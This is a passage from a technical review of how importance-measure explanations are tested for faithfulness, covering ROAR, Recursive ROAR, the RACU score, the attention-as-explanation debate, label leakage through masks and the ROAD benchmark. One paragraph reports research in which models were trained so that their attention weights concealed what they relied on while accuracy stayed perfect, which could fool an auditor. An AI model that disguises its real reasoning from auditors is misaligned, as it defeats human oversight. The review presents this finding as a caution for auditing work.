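The check shows that recursion can recover the correct order when the explanation is good. It is less informative about bad explanations, since a linear model's weights are about as faithful as an explanation can be. The task is also much smaller than the real ones. The synthetic curves count removals one feature at a time, whereas a 10% step in a long document masks dozens of tokens before importance is recomputed.

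### ROAR and Recursive ROAR on real text

The text experiments covered eight tasks. In two, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews (SST and IMDB), and in one it judges whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Two use hospital notes from the MIMIC database to classify diabetes and anaemia. The other three are bAbI tasks, in which a model reads a short artificial story and answers a question about it.

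The paper used a BiLSTM with attention, which processes a text in both directions and then weights its tokens, and RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 125 million parameters pretrained on a large body of English text. Retraining RoBERTa means fine-tuning the pretrained model again, so each new model starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

The comparison of the two procedures used the BiLSTM, and the difference was clearest on the Diabetes task. Ordinary ROAR did not show the gradient to be faithful there, but Recursive ROAR did, because masking by the gradient lowered performance below the random baseline. Redundancy is a natural explanation, since a long hospital note can mention a diagnosis in one place, insulin in another and blood sugar readings in a third. If the diagnosis is masked, a retrained model can learn to use the other two.

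The result is good evidence that ROAR can miss a useful importance measure, but weaker evidence that the gradient explained the original Diabetes model. The two procedures mask the same tokens in the first round, so apart from chance differences in training, the gradient's improvement must come from the later rankings. Those rankings explain models trained on notes with some tokens already masked. The gradient may have been equally faithful to the original model, but the comparison can't confirm it.

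### Masking one token at a time

Recursive ROAR accounts for redundancy only between rounds. Within a round, it masks a batch of tokens chosen from a single ranking, as ordinary ROAR does. The paper tested how much this matters by masking one token per round, retraining and recomputing importance each time, until ten tokens were masked. The table compares performance at that point with performance after a single 10% round.

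| Task and importance measure | After one round of 10% | After ten rounds of one token |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa | 65% (about 51 tokens masked) | 55% (10 tokens masked) |
| bAbI-3, gradient | 65% (about 30 tokens masked) | 30% (10 tokens masked) |

In both cases, masking fewer tokens lowered performance more. On Diabetes, masking ten tokens chosen one at a time lowered performance by 10 points more than masking a batch of 50. The gap on bAbI-3 was 35 points. Differences this large can change how a measure is judged, because its curve may lie close to the random baseline with one step size and well below it with another.

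The number of tokens masked per round affects the curve. Suppose a text contains $k$ words that each reveal the label, and every retrained model relies on just one of them. A faithful measure ranks that word first but need not rank the other revealing words above the rest of the text. Masking one token per round removes all the revealing words after $k$ tokens. Masking $b$ tokens per round may take as many as $kb$ tokens, because each round is certain to include only one revealing word. With three such words and 51 tokens masked per round, performance might not collapse until 153 tokens are masked, compared with three when tokens are masked one at a time.

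Real models usually draw on several words at once, so the difference should be smaller than in this example. Redundancy may not explain all of it. A new model can get more clues about the label from a batch of 51 masks than from ten, which would also keep performance higher. This possibility is particularly relevant to bAbI-3, where an answer depends on three supporting facts that a story need not repeat. Losing any one of them could make the question unanswerable, so it is less clear why 30 masks would leave the answer intact when ten do not.

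Ordinary ROAR effectively uses one ranking for the entire text. Recursive ROAR recomputes the ranking after masking each 10% of the text, and the finest possible version recomputes it after every token. The one-token results suggest that steps of 10% only partly solve ROAR's redundancy problem, at least for long texts, although Madsen and colleagues later wrote, in their work on models trained to handle masks, that recursion had solved it.

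A step of 10% masks two tokens in a 20-token sentence and 51 in a 510-token hospital note. In the short sentence, the recomputed importance can therefore reflect a model's switch to another word almost immediately. If the same measure looks better on short reviews than on long notes, the larger batches in the notes may be part of the reason. The official code also allows masking a fixed number of tokens, but ten tokens can be half of one text and 2% of another. Madsen also warns that the conclusion from the first ten tokens may change if the test continues.

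### The cost of retraining

Smaller masking steps quickly become impractical because each added step requires training more models. With steps of 10%, each importance measure requires nine models trained on partly masked inputs, since all measures share the same models at 0% and 100%. The experiments used five random seeds, so testing one measure on one task takes 45 models. Masking a 510-token text one token at a time would take 509 models per seed, or 2,545 in all.

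The paper evaluated attention, the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients as importance measures. Even in the coarser version, testing all four and the random baseline on eight tasks requires training 1,800 models on partly masked inputs for one architecture, plus 80 models for the two ends of the curves. The scores and curves must be computed again for any new architecture.

At the same masking ratios, Recursive ROAR trains as many models as ordinary ROAR but takes longer to produce them. Ordinary ROAR can train all nine masked models at once because every ranking comes from the original model. Recursive ROAR has to finish each round before starting the next, and it explains every training and test text nine times instead of once. With 25 points along the path, Integrated Gradients would need 225 gradient calculations per text instead of 25.

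This rules out some widely used importance measures, and the paper gives SHAP as an example. SHAP estimates a token's average contribution across many combinations of visible and hidden tokens, so explaining a single text can require many model runs. If it took 1,000 runs per text, nine rankings of 10,000 texts would require 90 million runs for each seed, in addition to the training. A measure like this may be practical for explaining one prediction but still require too much computation to test with Recursive ROAR.

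Testing large models this way is infeasible for a similar reason. The paper names T5, a family of Google language models whose largest version has 11 billion parameters, 88 times as many as RoBERTa-base. A well-equipped laboratory could fine-tune such a model once, but Recursive ROAR would require 45 fine-tuned copies for each measure on each task.

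## The area between curves as one score, 2022

Testing several importance measures on eight tasks and two models produces dozens of performance curves, too many to compare by eye. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* therefore reduces each curve to one score, the area between it and the random baseline as a share of the largest area possible. The abstract published in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, calls this score area-between-curves (ABC). Madsen and colleagues later call it the relative area between curves (RACU).

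### How to calculate RACU

Let $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_I$ be the masking ratios, from $r_0 = 0$ to $r_I = 1$. Let $b_i$ be the performance of the random baseline at ratio $r_i$, and $p_i$ the performance when the importance measure chooses the masks. Then

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

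Both sums use the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting strips. The top sum is the area between the baseline and the measure's curve. The bottom sum is the area between the baseline and a flat line at $b_I$, the performance on fully masked texts. An imaginary ideal ranking would produce this flat line, because performance would drop to $b_I$ as soon as masking began.

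Suppose a classifier gets 90% of intact texts right and 50% of fully masked ones, and the test uses steps of 25%.

| Masking ratio | Random baseline | Importance measure | Baseline minus measure | Baseline minus fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

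Between 0% and 25% masking, the gap between the two curves averages 0.075, so the first strip has an area of 0.25 × 0.075 = 0.01875. The other three strips have areas of 0.04125, 0.035 and 0.0125, for a total of 0.1075. The same calculation on the last column gives 0.245. RACU is 0.1075 divided by 0.245, or 43.9%.

Since the masking ratio runs from 0 to 1, each area is also an average over all ratios. In this example, masking by the measure lowers accuracy by an average of 10.75 percentage points more than random masking does. The ideal ranking would lower it by 24.5 points more.

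The division lets people compare tasks on which models have different amounts of performance to lose. On a harder task where every value in the table was half as far above 0.50, the baseline would fall from 0.70 to 0.50 and the measure's curve would start 0.70, 0.60, 0.55. The area between the curves and the largest possible area would both halve, the former to 0.05375, so RACU would still be 43.9%.

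### What high, low and negative scores mean

A score of 100% means that the measure did as well as the ideal ranking. In practice no measure can quite reach 100%, because both curves must start at the performance on intact texts. If accuracy in the example dropped to 0.50 at the first step and stayed there, the area would be 0.195 and RACU 79.6%. Smaller steps raise this limit. With a baseline that falls in a straight line, the limit is 75% for steps of 25% and 90% for steps of 10%.

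These limits hold only if performance never drops below its level on fully masked texts. Madsen and colleagues explain that signed scores can push it lower. In a mixed film review, a signed measure can mask all the praise first and leave the complaints, so the model confidently predicts the wrong label, which is worse than guessing from an empty text. On the film review task SST, signed leave-one-out scored 171.3% on a RoBERTa model that Madsen and colleagues had trained to handle masked text, while the unsigned version scored 54.9%. They therefore also report the area before division. The ranking that the formula treats as ideal is ideal only for unsigned measures.

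A score of zero means the measure did no better than random masking on average, and a negative score means it did worse. Negative scores have no fixed lower limit. A measure that kept accuracy at 0.90 until the final step of the example would score −42.9%.

The numerator determines the sign of the score, because the denominator is positive as long as models do better, on average, on randomly masked texts than on fully masked ones. The denominator therefore affects the size of the score but not which side of the baseline the curve is on.

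### The same measure on two models

The paper reported the score, with 95% confidence intervals, for all four importance measures on the eight text tasks, using both the BiLSTM and RoBERTa-base. Its main conclusion was that faithfulness depends on the model and the task.

On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, Integrated Gradients scored very differently depending on the model. It scored −13.9% for the BiLSTM, so masking words by its ranking did less damage than masking random words. For RoBERTa it scored 56.7%, more than halfway from random to the ideal.

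The normaliser cannot explain this reversal. If the largest possible area for the BiLSTM were twice as big, the score would still be negative, at about −7%. Chance is also unlikely to explain a gap of 70.6 points. Madsen and colleagues give intervals for six of RoBERTa's Recursive ROAR scores, and none extends more than 4.8 points from its score.

It is less certain that Integrated Gradients explains RoBERTa well and the BiLSTM badly. The RoBERTa models share their pretrained weights, so they may be more alike than the BiLSTMs are, and a ranking made for one may work better for another. The positions of the masks may also give clues that help the two architectures by different amounts. Despite these problems, a high positive score is fairly good evidence for a measure, but a negative score is harder to interpret.

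A different kind of test supports the idea that the best measure varies with the model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words that decided the label, so they knew which tokens an importance measure should rank first. In the simplest version, they took texts from an existing dataset, inserted a made-up token such as "#0" or "#1" at a random place and set the label to match it. They enlarged the dataset by 20% with these texts, then trained an LSTM (a recurrent network, like the BiLSTM) and BERT (a transformer, like RoBERTa).

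A test confirmed that the models had learned to use the planted tokens. On texts that all contained these tokens, every model got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. No other words in those texts predicted the label, so a faithful measure had to rank the planted tokens highest. Harder versions used two tokens that predicted the label only in combination or only by their order.

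Some of the most popular versions of the measures did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Madsen and colleagues interpret these results, like their own, as showing that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. The agreement is useful because the two tests have different weaknesses. Bastings and colleagues did not mask tokens and retrain, so neither redundancy nor the positions of masks could distort their results. But a measure that finds an artificial token that determines the answer by itself may still miss the subtler evidence in an ordinary review.

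They also show that a name such as "Integrated Gradients" covers several methods. They tried eight versions of it, varying the reference input, the number of points along the path and whether the calculation explained a probability or the raw output it was computed from. They tried six versions of the gradient, partly because each token enters the network as a long list of numbers and there are several ways to combine the derivatives into one score. These choices significantly affected the results. The SNLI scores therefore apply to only one version of Integrated Gradients, and another might do better on the BiLSTM.

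### How the order changes between tasks

Madsen and colleagues' scores for RoBERTa-base depend on the task. The table gives RACU under Recursive ROAR, in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each answer in bAbI-2 depends on two supporting facts in the story.

| Importance measure | SST | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 57.8 (55.8 to 59.8) |
| Input times gradient | 18.6 (14.0 to 22.7) | 48.1 (44.6 to 51.3) |
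| Integrated Gradients | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) |

All six scores are well above zero, so all three measures beat random masking on both tasks. But Integrated Gradients ranks first on SST and last on bAbI-2. The intervals for Integrated Gradients and the gradient don't overlap on either task. Within each column, all measures share the same baseline and normaliser, so dividing by the normaliser can't have changed their order.

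The higher scores on bAbI-2 are harder to interpret. Many sentences in a bAbI-2 story are irrelevant to the question, so random masking may mostly hide irrelevant words, and a good ranking could do much better. In a short review, redundant words may limit how well even a good ranking does in the first few rounds. The gap between the columns may therefore reflect how evidence is distributed in the two tasks as much as how well each measure explains RoBERTa.

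The order on bAbI-2 also depends on how the model was trained. On the RoBERTa model that Madsen and colleagues trained to handle masks, which needed no retraining during the test, the gradient scored 96.3% and Integrated Gradients 98.3%, with overlapping intervals. On SST, Integrated Gradients was still ahead with the same model, by 45.3% to 40.4%. The reversal between tasks is clear for Recursive ROAR, but it may not reflect how well each measure explains RoBERTa in general. It still shows that someone who tested the measures only on film reviews could choose the wrong one for another task, even with the same architecture and test.

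### Whether Integrated Gradients is worth its cost

Integrated Gradients has a good theoretical justification. The plain gradient can be close to zero when a well-trained model is already confident, because a tiny change to a decisive word no longer affects the output. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path.

In the paper, Integrated Gradients used 50 points along the path, so it took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Its RACU was 6.8 points better than the plain gradient's on SST but 15.8 points worse on bAbI-2, and on SNLI with the BiLSTM it was worse than random. According to the 2021 abstract, the extra computation is rarely justified.

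The advice to try the gradient first matters most to people who explain whole datasets, as in a benchmark. For a single prediction, the 50 gradient calculations in Integrated Gradients take little compute on a model the size of RoBERTa-base, so the extra computation is a weak reason to avoid the method. The stronger reason to try the gradient first is that Integrated Gradients was not reliably better.

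The 2021 abstract also reports that measures considered unfaithful in computer vision did well on text. Part of the apparent advantage of text may come from differences in method. In their photograph experiments, Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores and did not recompute importance. The text experiments did recompute it, and Madsen and colleagues list the text measures in unsigned versions.

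### Attention as an explanation

The paper tested a BiLSTM because researchers had been arguing since 2019 about whether the model's attention weights explain its predictions, and it took its tasks largely from that debate. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) had concluded that they generally do not. According to the EMNLP abstract, faithfulness varies with the model and the task, which contradicts earlier evaluations of attention. The disagreement is partly about what each test measured.

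Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention agreed with other importance measures. They used Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often two rankings put each pair of words in a text in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average correlations between attention and the gradient for the BiLSTM and for a much simpler model that processes each word separately and takes a weighted average. Ranges cover the different labels.

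| Task | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| SST | 19 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| bAbI-3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 |

Attention can correlate weakly with the gradient and still pass a masking test. Suppose three words decide the prediction for a 100-word review. Attention and the gradient both rank these three words at the top, in the same order, and order the other 97 at random. The rankings are certain to agree on only the 294 of 4,950 word pairs that include a decisive word, so the expected correlation is about 0.06, even though both measures rank every word that matters first. A masking test with steps of 10% would mask all three words in the first round under either ranking.

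Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words may lower the correlation and that agreement could be strong for the top few words alone. They doubt that this explains their results, because the gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much more than either did with attention, and the same unimportant words should have lowered that agreement too. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that attention differs from two other measures, not which one is right. If the gradient's faithfulness also changes with the task, as the RACU results suggest, the gradient is a poor standard.

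In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in a trained model and kept everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 on the classification tasks. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste", but weights that stressed "was" instead produced the same prediction. They argue that a heatmap is misleading if a very different one fits the prediction equally well. In positive cases from the Diabetes task, however, changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few words clearly indicate the disease.

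In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that the model would never have produced the substitute weights. Training had fitted the attention layer and the rest of the network to each other, and Jain and Wallace separated them. The search also had a lot of freedom, since an IMDB review has 179 attention weights on average, all combined into a single output. Unsurprisingly, many combinations give the same answer. In their view, attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only possible one.

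Recursive ROAR avoids this objection because it changes the text and uses the model's own attention weights. It doesn't require attention to agree with another measure, and attention can pass the test even if several different heatmaps would fit the same prediction. This is a weaker requirement than the one Jain and Wallace had in mind.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention by replacing the learned weights with equal weights for every position and retraining. On Diabetes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On SST, it fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. They conclude that attention can't be the explanation where a model doesn't need it. This is one plausible reason why attention's faithfulness varies by task, even for models with the same design.

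They then gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that reads each word on its own. On Diabetes, the simpler network scored 0.753 with these weights, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain useful information about words. But this experiment, like ROAR, uses one model's performance to evaluate another model's ranking.

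*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports the earlier experiment closest to a masking test. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, starting with the largest, and rescaled the rest so they still added up to one. They counted how many weights they had to remove before the predicted class changed. Removing weights in order of attention often changed the prediction sooner than removing them in random order, but ranking them by gradient usually changed it sooner still. For ten of the 16 models that mixed information between neighbouring words, ranking by gradient required removing fewer weights than ranking by attention in more than half of the test texts.

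This result fits better with the RACU results than Serrano and Smith's sceptical conclusion suggests. They describe attention as a noisy indicator because better rankings exist. Under RACU, any ranking that beats random masking counts as at least somewhat faithful, so attention could get a positive score in both studies and still be a poor choice. The studies also differ in that Serrano and Smith removed the network's internal representations of words, whereas Recursive ROAR masks the words themselves.

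That difference matters because a BiLSTM applies attention to internal representations that already combine information from many words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how widely the influence on each representation was spread, from 0 (a single input word) to 1 (all words equally). The average for a BiLSTM was 0.71 on IMDB and 0.93 on SST. A large weight on the position of "superb" may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence. When the model was forced to put its attention on fewer positions, the correlation between attention and the other importance measures fell further.

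Anyone who shows attention as a heatmap over words assumes that each position represents its own word. Recursive ROAR tests this assumption together with the attention weights. If attention is high at the right position but the information there came from a different word, the test masks the wrong word and performance stays high. A poor score for attention could therefore mean that the weights are uninformative, or that they correctly show which positions the network uses but those positions don't match the words in the heatmap. In Jain and Wallace's experiment, attention agreed much better with the gradient in the averaging model, which keeps the words separate until the end.

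Even a high score would not make attention safe for auditing a model whose developer might want to hide something. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models with a penalty on attention to chosen words. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a short biography, which the researchers had labelled using only the pronouns. An ordinary BiLSTM put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. With the penalty, that share fell to less than a millionth of one per cent, but the model still got every answer right.

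Recursive ROAR would reveal the trick if every round of retraining included the same penalty. Attention would rank the pronouns last, so the test would mask other words first and accuracy would stay high until late in the test. An auditor who knew only the architecture and retrained it without the penalty would get undistorted attention weights from the second round onwards, and might give attention a good score that does not apply to the model under investigation.

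## Label information in the mask, 2022

A performance curve should fall, or at least stay level, as a test masks more of the input. Some of the curves in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* rose instead. This can happen because of class leakage, in which the choice of features to mask depends on the label and a model retrained on the masked inputs learns to infer the label from that choice. One cause is that the importance scores use the correct label, so masking removes evidence from one class and leaves it in another. The positions of the masked features can also leak the label, because they may reveal what was masked.

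### Importance scores for the correct label

The text experiments explained the model's output for the correct label, even when the model predicted a different one. Suppose "bad" is strong evidence that a film review is negative. An importance measure ranks the word highly in negative reviews, so the test masks it there. In a positive review ("not a bad film"), the word does not support the correct label and may stay visible. A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means the review is positive.

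Masking can turn even a weak clue into a stronger one. The paper gives a thought experiment about the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose it appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A model that uses only this word can get 120 of the 200 reviews right, or 60%. If the test masks "and" only in positive reviews, every visible "and" comes from a negative review. The model can then label those 40 reviews negative and all the others positive, and get 140 right, or 70%.

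The paper uses the correct label to keep a model's accuracy separate from the faithfulness of its explanations. If a model wrongly calls a review positive, masking the words behind that prediction may correct the mistake and raise performance, even though the explanation was faithful. However, nobody knows the correct label when explaining a new prediction, so the benchmark tests explanations that users could not normally obtain.

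In Recursive ROAR with RoBERTa, performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at a masking ratio of 60%. When the test masked one token per round, performance rose after two tokens had been masked using Integrated Gradients. Curves also rose for the BiLSTM on the bAbI tasks. In ordinary ROAR, they rose for the BiLSTM on SNLI and for RoBERTa on bAbI. Most of these cases involve bAbI's artificial stories, which the paper describes as somewhat encouraging. But a curve rises only if the leaked label information outweighs the information that masking removes. A smaller leak would make the curve fall more slowly, which is much harder to notice.

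Recursive ROAR can limit the problem. Once a model relies on the visible "and", a faithful measure should rank that word highly and the next round should mask it. This may not work if other words rank higher, and the new masks may leak the label too.

A single area score doesn't show whether the ranking was poor or the masks revealed the answers. For example, Integrated Gradients got a RACU of −27.9% for RoBERTa on bAbI-3, and either could explain that score.

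The paper claims that leakage can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful, because leaked information helps the retrained model, which raises the curve and lowers the measure's score. This is correct for leaked information, but using the correct label can also have the opposite effect. Suppose every review contains two key words, and each independently points to the correct sentiment 75% of the time. The original model gives them equal weight, and the test masks one of them.

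- If the test picks a word at random, the remaining word is right in 75% of reviews, and so is a retrained model that follows it.
- If a signed measure explains the correct label, the test masks a word that points to that label whenever there is one. The remaining word is right only if both words were, which happens in about 56% of reviews (0.75 × 0.75).

The signed measure beats the random baseline by 19 points, although the two words mattered equally to the original model. It does so because its scores depend on which word supports the correct label.

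The claim also doesn't extend to tests that keep the top-ranked features, where higher performance means a better score. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that the top-ranked features can predict the correct label better than the whole input, because the ranking leaves out evidence for other labels. In their example, a hospital note says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without the word "denies" the chance might appear to be 80%. If the patient was readmitted, the shortened note looks like the better predictor.

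Using the predicted class avoids part of the problem, because the scores then depend only on the input and the model. Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected features then cannot, on average, predict the true label better than the full input does. Hooker and colleagues used the predicted class in their photograph experiments. But the mask can still reveal the prediction, and a good classifier's predictions are usually right, so a retrained model could recover most of the original model's accuracy from the mask alone.

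### The position of the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates leakage by position with the task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, and the test covers it with a patch of constant colour. Because the patch is on the same side as the object was, a retrained model can tell the class from the patch's position and get every image right. ROAR therefore gives a good explanation a bad score.

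*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had already reported an extreme case in L2X, which trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from that selection. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single selected pixel per image. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, so the selecting network must have recognised the digit itself and signalled the answer through the pixel's position. The paper warns that a model retrained for ROAR can learn this kind of code. Most importance measures don't train a network to send such signals, but their masks can still carry information about the label because they follow the shapes in the image.

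### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to work out how much of a ROAR result comes from the mask. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so in a task with two equally common classes, an image that always reveals the class carries one bit of information about it. If the image never helps identify the class, the mutual information is zero.

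This matters for ROAR because mutual information limits how accurate a classifier can be. Let $C$ be the class, $x'$ the masked image and $I(x';C)$ the mutual information between them. For two equally common classes, the accuracy of the best possible classifier lies within these bounds:

$$\frac{1 + I(x';C)}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}\big(1 - I(x';C)\big)$$

Here $H_2^{-1}$ converts the remaining uncertainty in bits into the accuracy it allows, a value between 50% and 100%. With half a bit of information, the best accuracy is between 75% and about 89%. More information usually, but not always, means higher accuracy, because the ranges for different amounts of information overlap.

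Now let $M$ be the mask, a list of which pixels the test removed. The masked image and the mask together contain a certain amount of information about the class, which can be added up in either order:

$$I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M) \;=\; I(C;x') + I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side counts what the mask reveals, then what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The right side starts with the image, then counts what the mask adds. The vertical bar means "given". Moving one term across gives the decomposition:

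$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

ROAR is supposed to measure the feature information, which is what the remaining pixels add. The mask information also raises the outcome, unless the mitigator cancels it. The mitigator is the part of the mask's information about the label that can't be learned from the masked image. The harder it is to infer the mask from the masked image, the larger the mitigator can be.

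The mitigator, $I(C;M \mid x')$, is zero if every removed pixel is filled with the same colour and no original pixel has that colour. Anyone can then recover the mask by listing the pixels of that colour, so the mask adds no information beyond what the image already contains. All the mask information therefore counts towards the outcome.

The table applies this to the left-or-right task, assuming a plain background and an explanation that covers exactly the object. The first four numeric columns are in bits.

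| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Perfect copy of the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Both rows use the same explanation and mask. A hole filled with a constant colour reveals the class. If the fill matches the background, nothing shows where the object was, and accuracy falls to chance, as it should when the explanation is good.

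Leakage raises an explanation's score instead of lowering it when the least relevant pixels are removed first, because higher accuracy then counts in the explanation's favor. Rong and colleagues describe a useless explanation that always removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained model can predict the class from the mask, so the explanation gets the best possible score.

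The decomposition counts anything that both the mask and the remaining pixels reveal about the class as mask information. Suppose the explanation in the left-or-right task missed a shadow under the object. The shadow would also reveal the side, but the feature information would still be zero because the mask already reveals the class. High mask information therefore shows that a retrained model could have used the mask, but it doesn't prove that the model did.

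### A classifier that sees only the masks

To measure how much label information real masks contain, Rong and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 network on full images from CIFAR-10. It reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten classes. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each in its basic form and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They then trained another ResNet-18 on the resulting masks, which recorded only whether the test had removed each pixel.

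For SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy without access to any pixel values. The masks evidently held enough of an outline or pattern to identify most of the objects. Making such masks does not require the correct labels, since the images and the trained network already contain plenty of information about the class.

Rong and colleagues also checked whether the masks were visible in the filled images by training a small network with three convolutional layers to tell the original pixels from the replaced ones. The network made almost no mistakes when the fill was constant, so the mask information was large and the mitigator was close to zero, the combination that produces leakage.

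They conclude that the pixel values did not play an important part in the evaluation. That slightly overstates the result, because the remaining pixels may have held much of the same information. The accuracies also show that performance is an imperfect guide to mutual information. In ROAR with the same measure, retrained models never exceeded 75.6% accuracy, which is lower than the best result from masks alone. In principle, a constant-fill image contains the whole mask as well as the remaining pixels, so the best possible classifier would do at least as well on it as on the mask alone. The retrained networks must therefore have failed to use some of the available information.

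The experiment still gives a plausible reason for puzzling results elsewhere, including the below-random scores of the basic measures in the photograph experiments by Hooker and colleagues. Unlike randomly scattered masked pixels, which carry no information about the class, a mask that follows an object may carry a lot.

### Filling the holes

It is hard to choose masks that reveal nothing about the class, because a good explanation depends on what is in the image. Rong and colleagues instead tried to hide the mask with a fill that is hard to recognise. Ideally, the filled image would reveal almost nothing about the mask, so the mitigator would cancel the mask information and leave only the feature information.

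Their method, noisy linear imputation, uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with its direct neighbours and 0.82 with its diagonal neighbours.

1. For every removed pixel, write an equation that sets its value to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
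2. Insert the values of the neighbours that are still there. Removed neighbours stay in the equation as unknowns.
3. Solve all the equations together. Each one involves at most nine pixels, which keeps the calculation fast even for large holes.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a model can't spot the replaced pixels by checking whether they are exact averages.

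Suppose a test removes two adjacent pixels, $p$ and $q$, on either side of a vertical edge. Everything on the left has a brightness of 0.2 and everything on the right 0.8. The equations are

$$p = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + q) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)$$

$$q = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + p) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.37$ and $q \approx 0.63$. The fill continues the edge but softens it, whereas a constant fill would give both pixels the same value and leave a visible mark. In a large hole, the same averaging produces a smooth, blurry patch.

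The small detection network made far more mistakes on these images than on images with a constant fill, but it could still recognise some of the replaced pixels. These results support only the claim that the mask became harder to find, whereas *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says that the method effectively removes the mask's information from the image.

### ROAD and its results

The new fill also makes a masked image look more like an ordinary photograph, so Rong and colleagues reasoned that the original model might not need retraining. Their benchmark, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), ranks the pixels of each test image by relevance, removes a chosen share, fills the gaps by noisy linear imputation and measures the original model's accuracy. It repeats this at several masking ratios and can remove either the most or the least relevant pixels first.

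The paper tested whether different versions of the benchmark ranked the eight importance measures in the same order. It compared the two orders of removal, and the results with and without retraining. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The experiments on Food 101 used a ResNet-50 and required more than 1,000 training runs.

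| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant fill | CIFAR-10, noisy linear fill | Food 101, constant fill | Food 101, noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

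The new fill greatly improved consistency between the two removal orders on CIFAR-10. With retraining and a constant fill, SmoothGrad ranked worst of the four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best when the least relevant were removed first. Leakage would produce this pattern, because it raises accuracy in both orders. With the new fill, the four versions ranked the same in both orders, with SmoothGrad the best.

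Results with and without retraining agree strongly on both datasets, which is the main argument for skipping retraining. On CIFAR-10, evaluating Integrated Gradients took an average of 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33.3 seconds with ROAD on the same machine, or about 99% less time. Nearly all of the reduction comes from skipping retraining, since using the original model with a constant fill took only 18 seconds.

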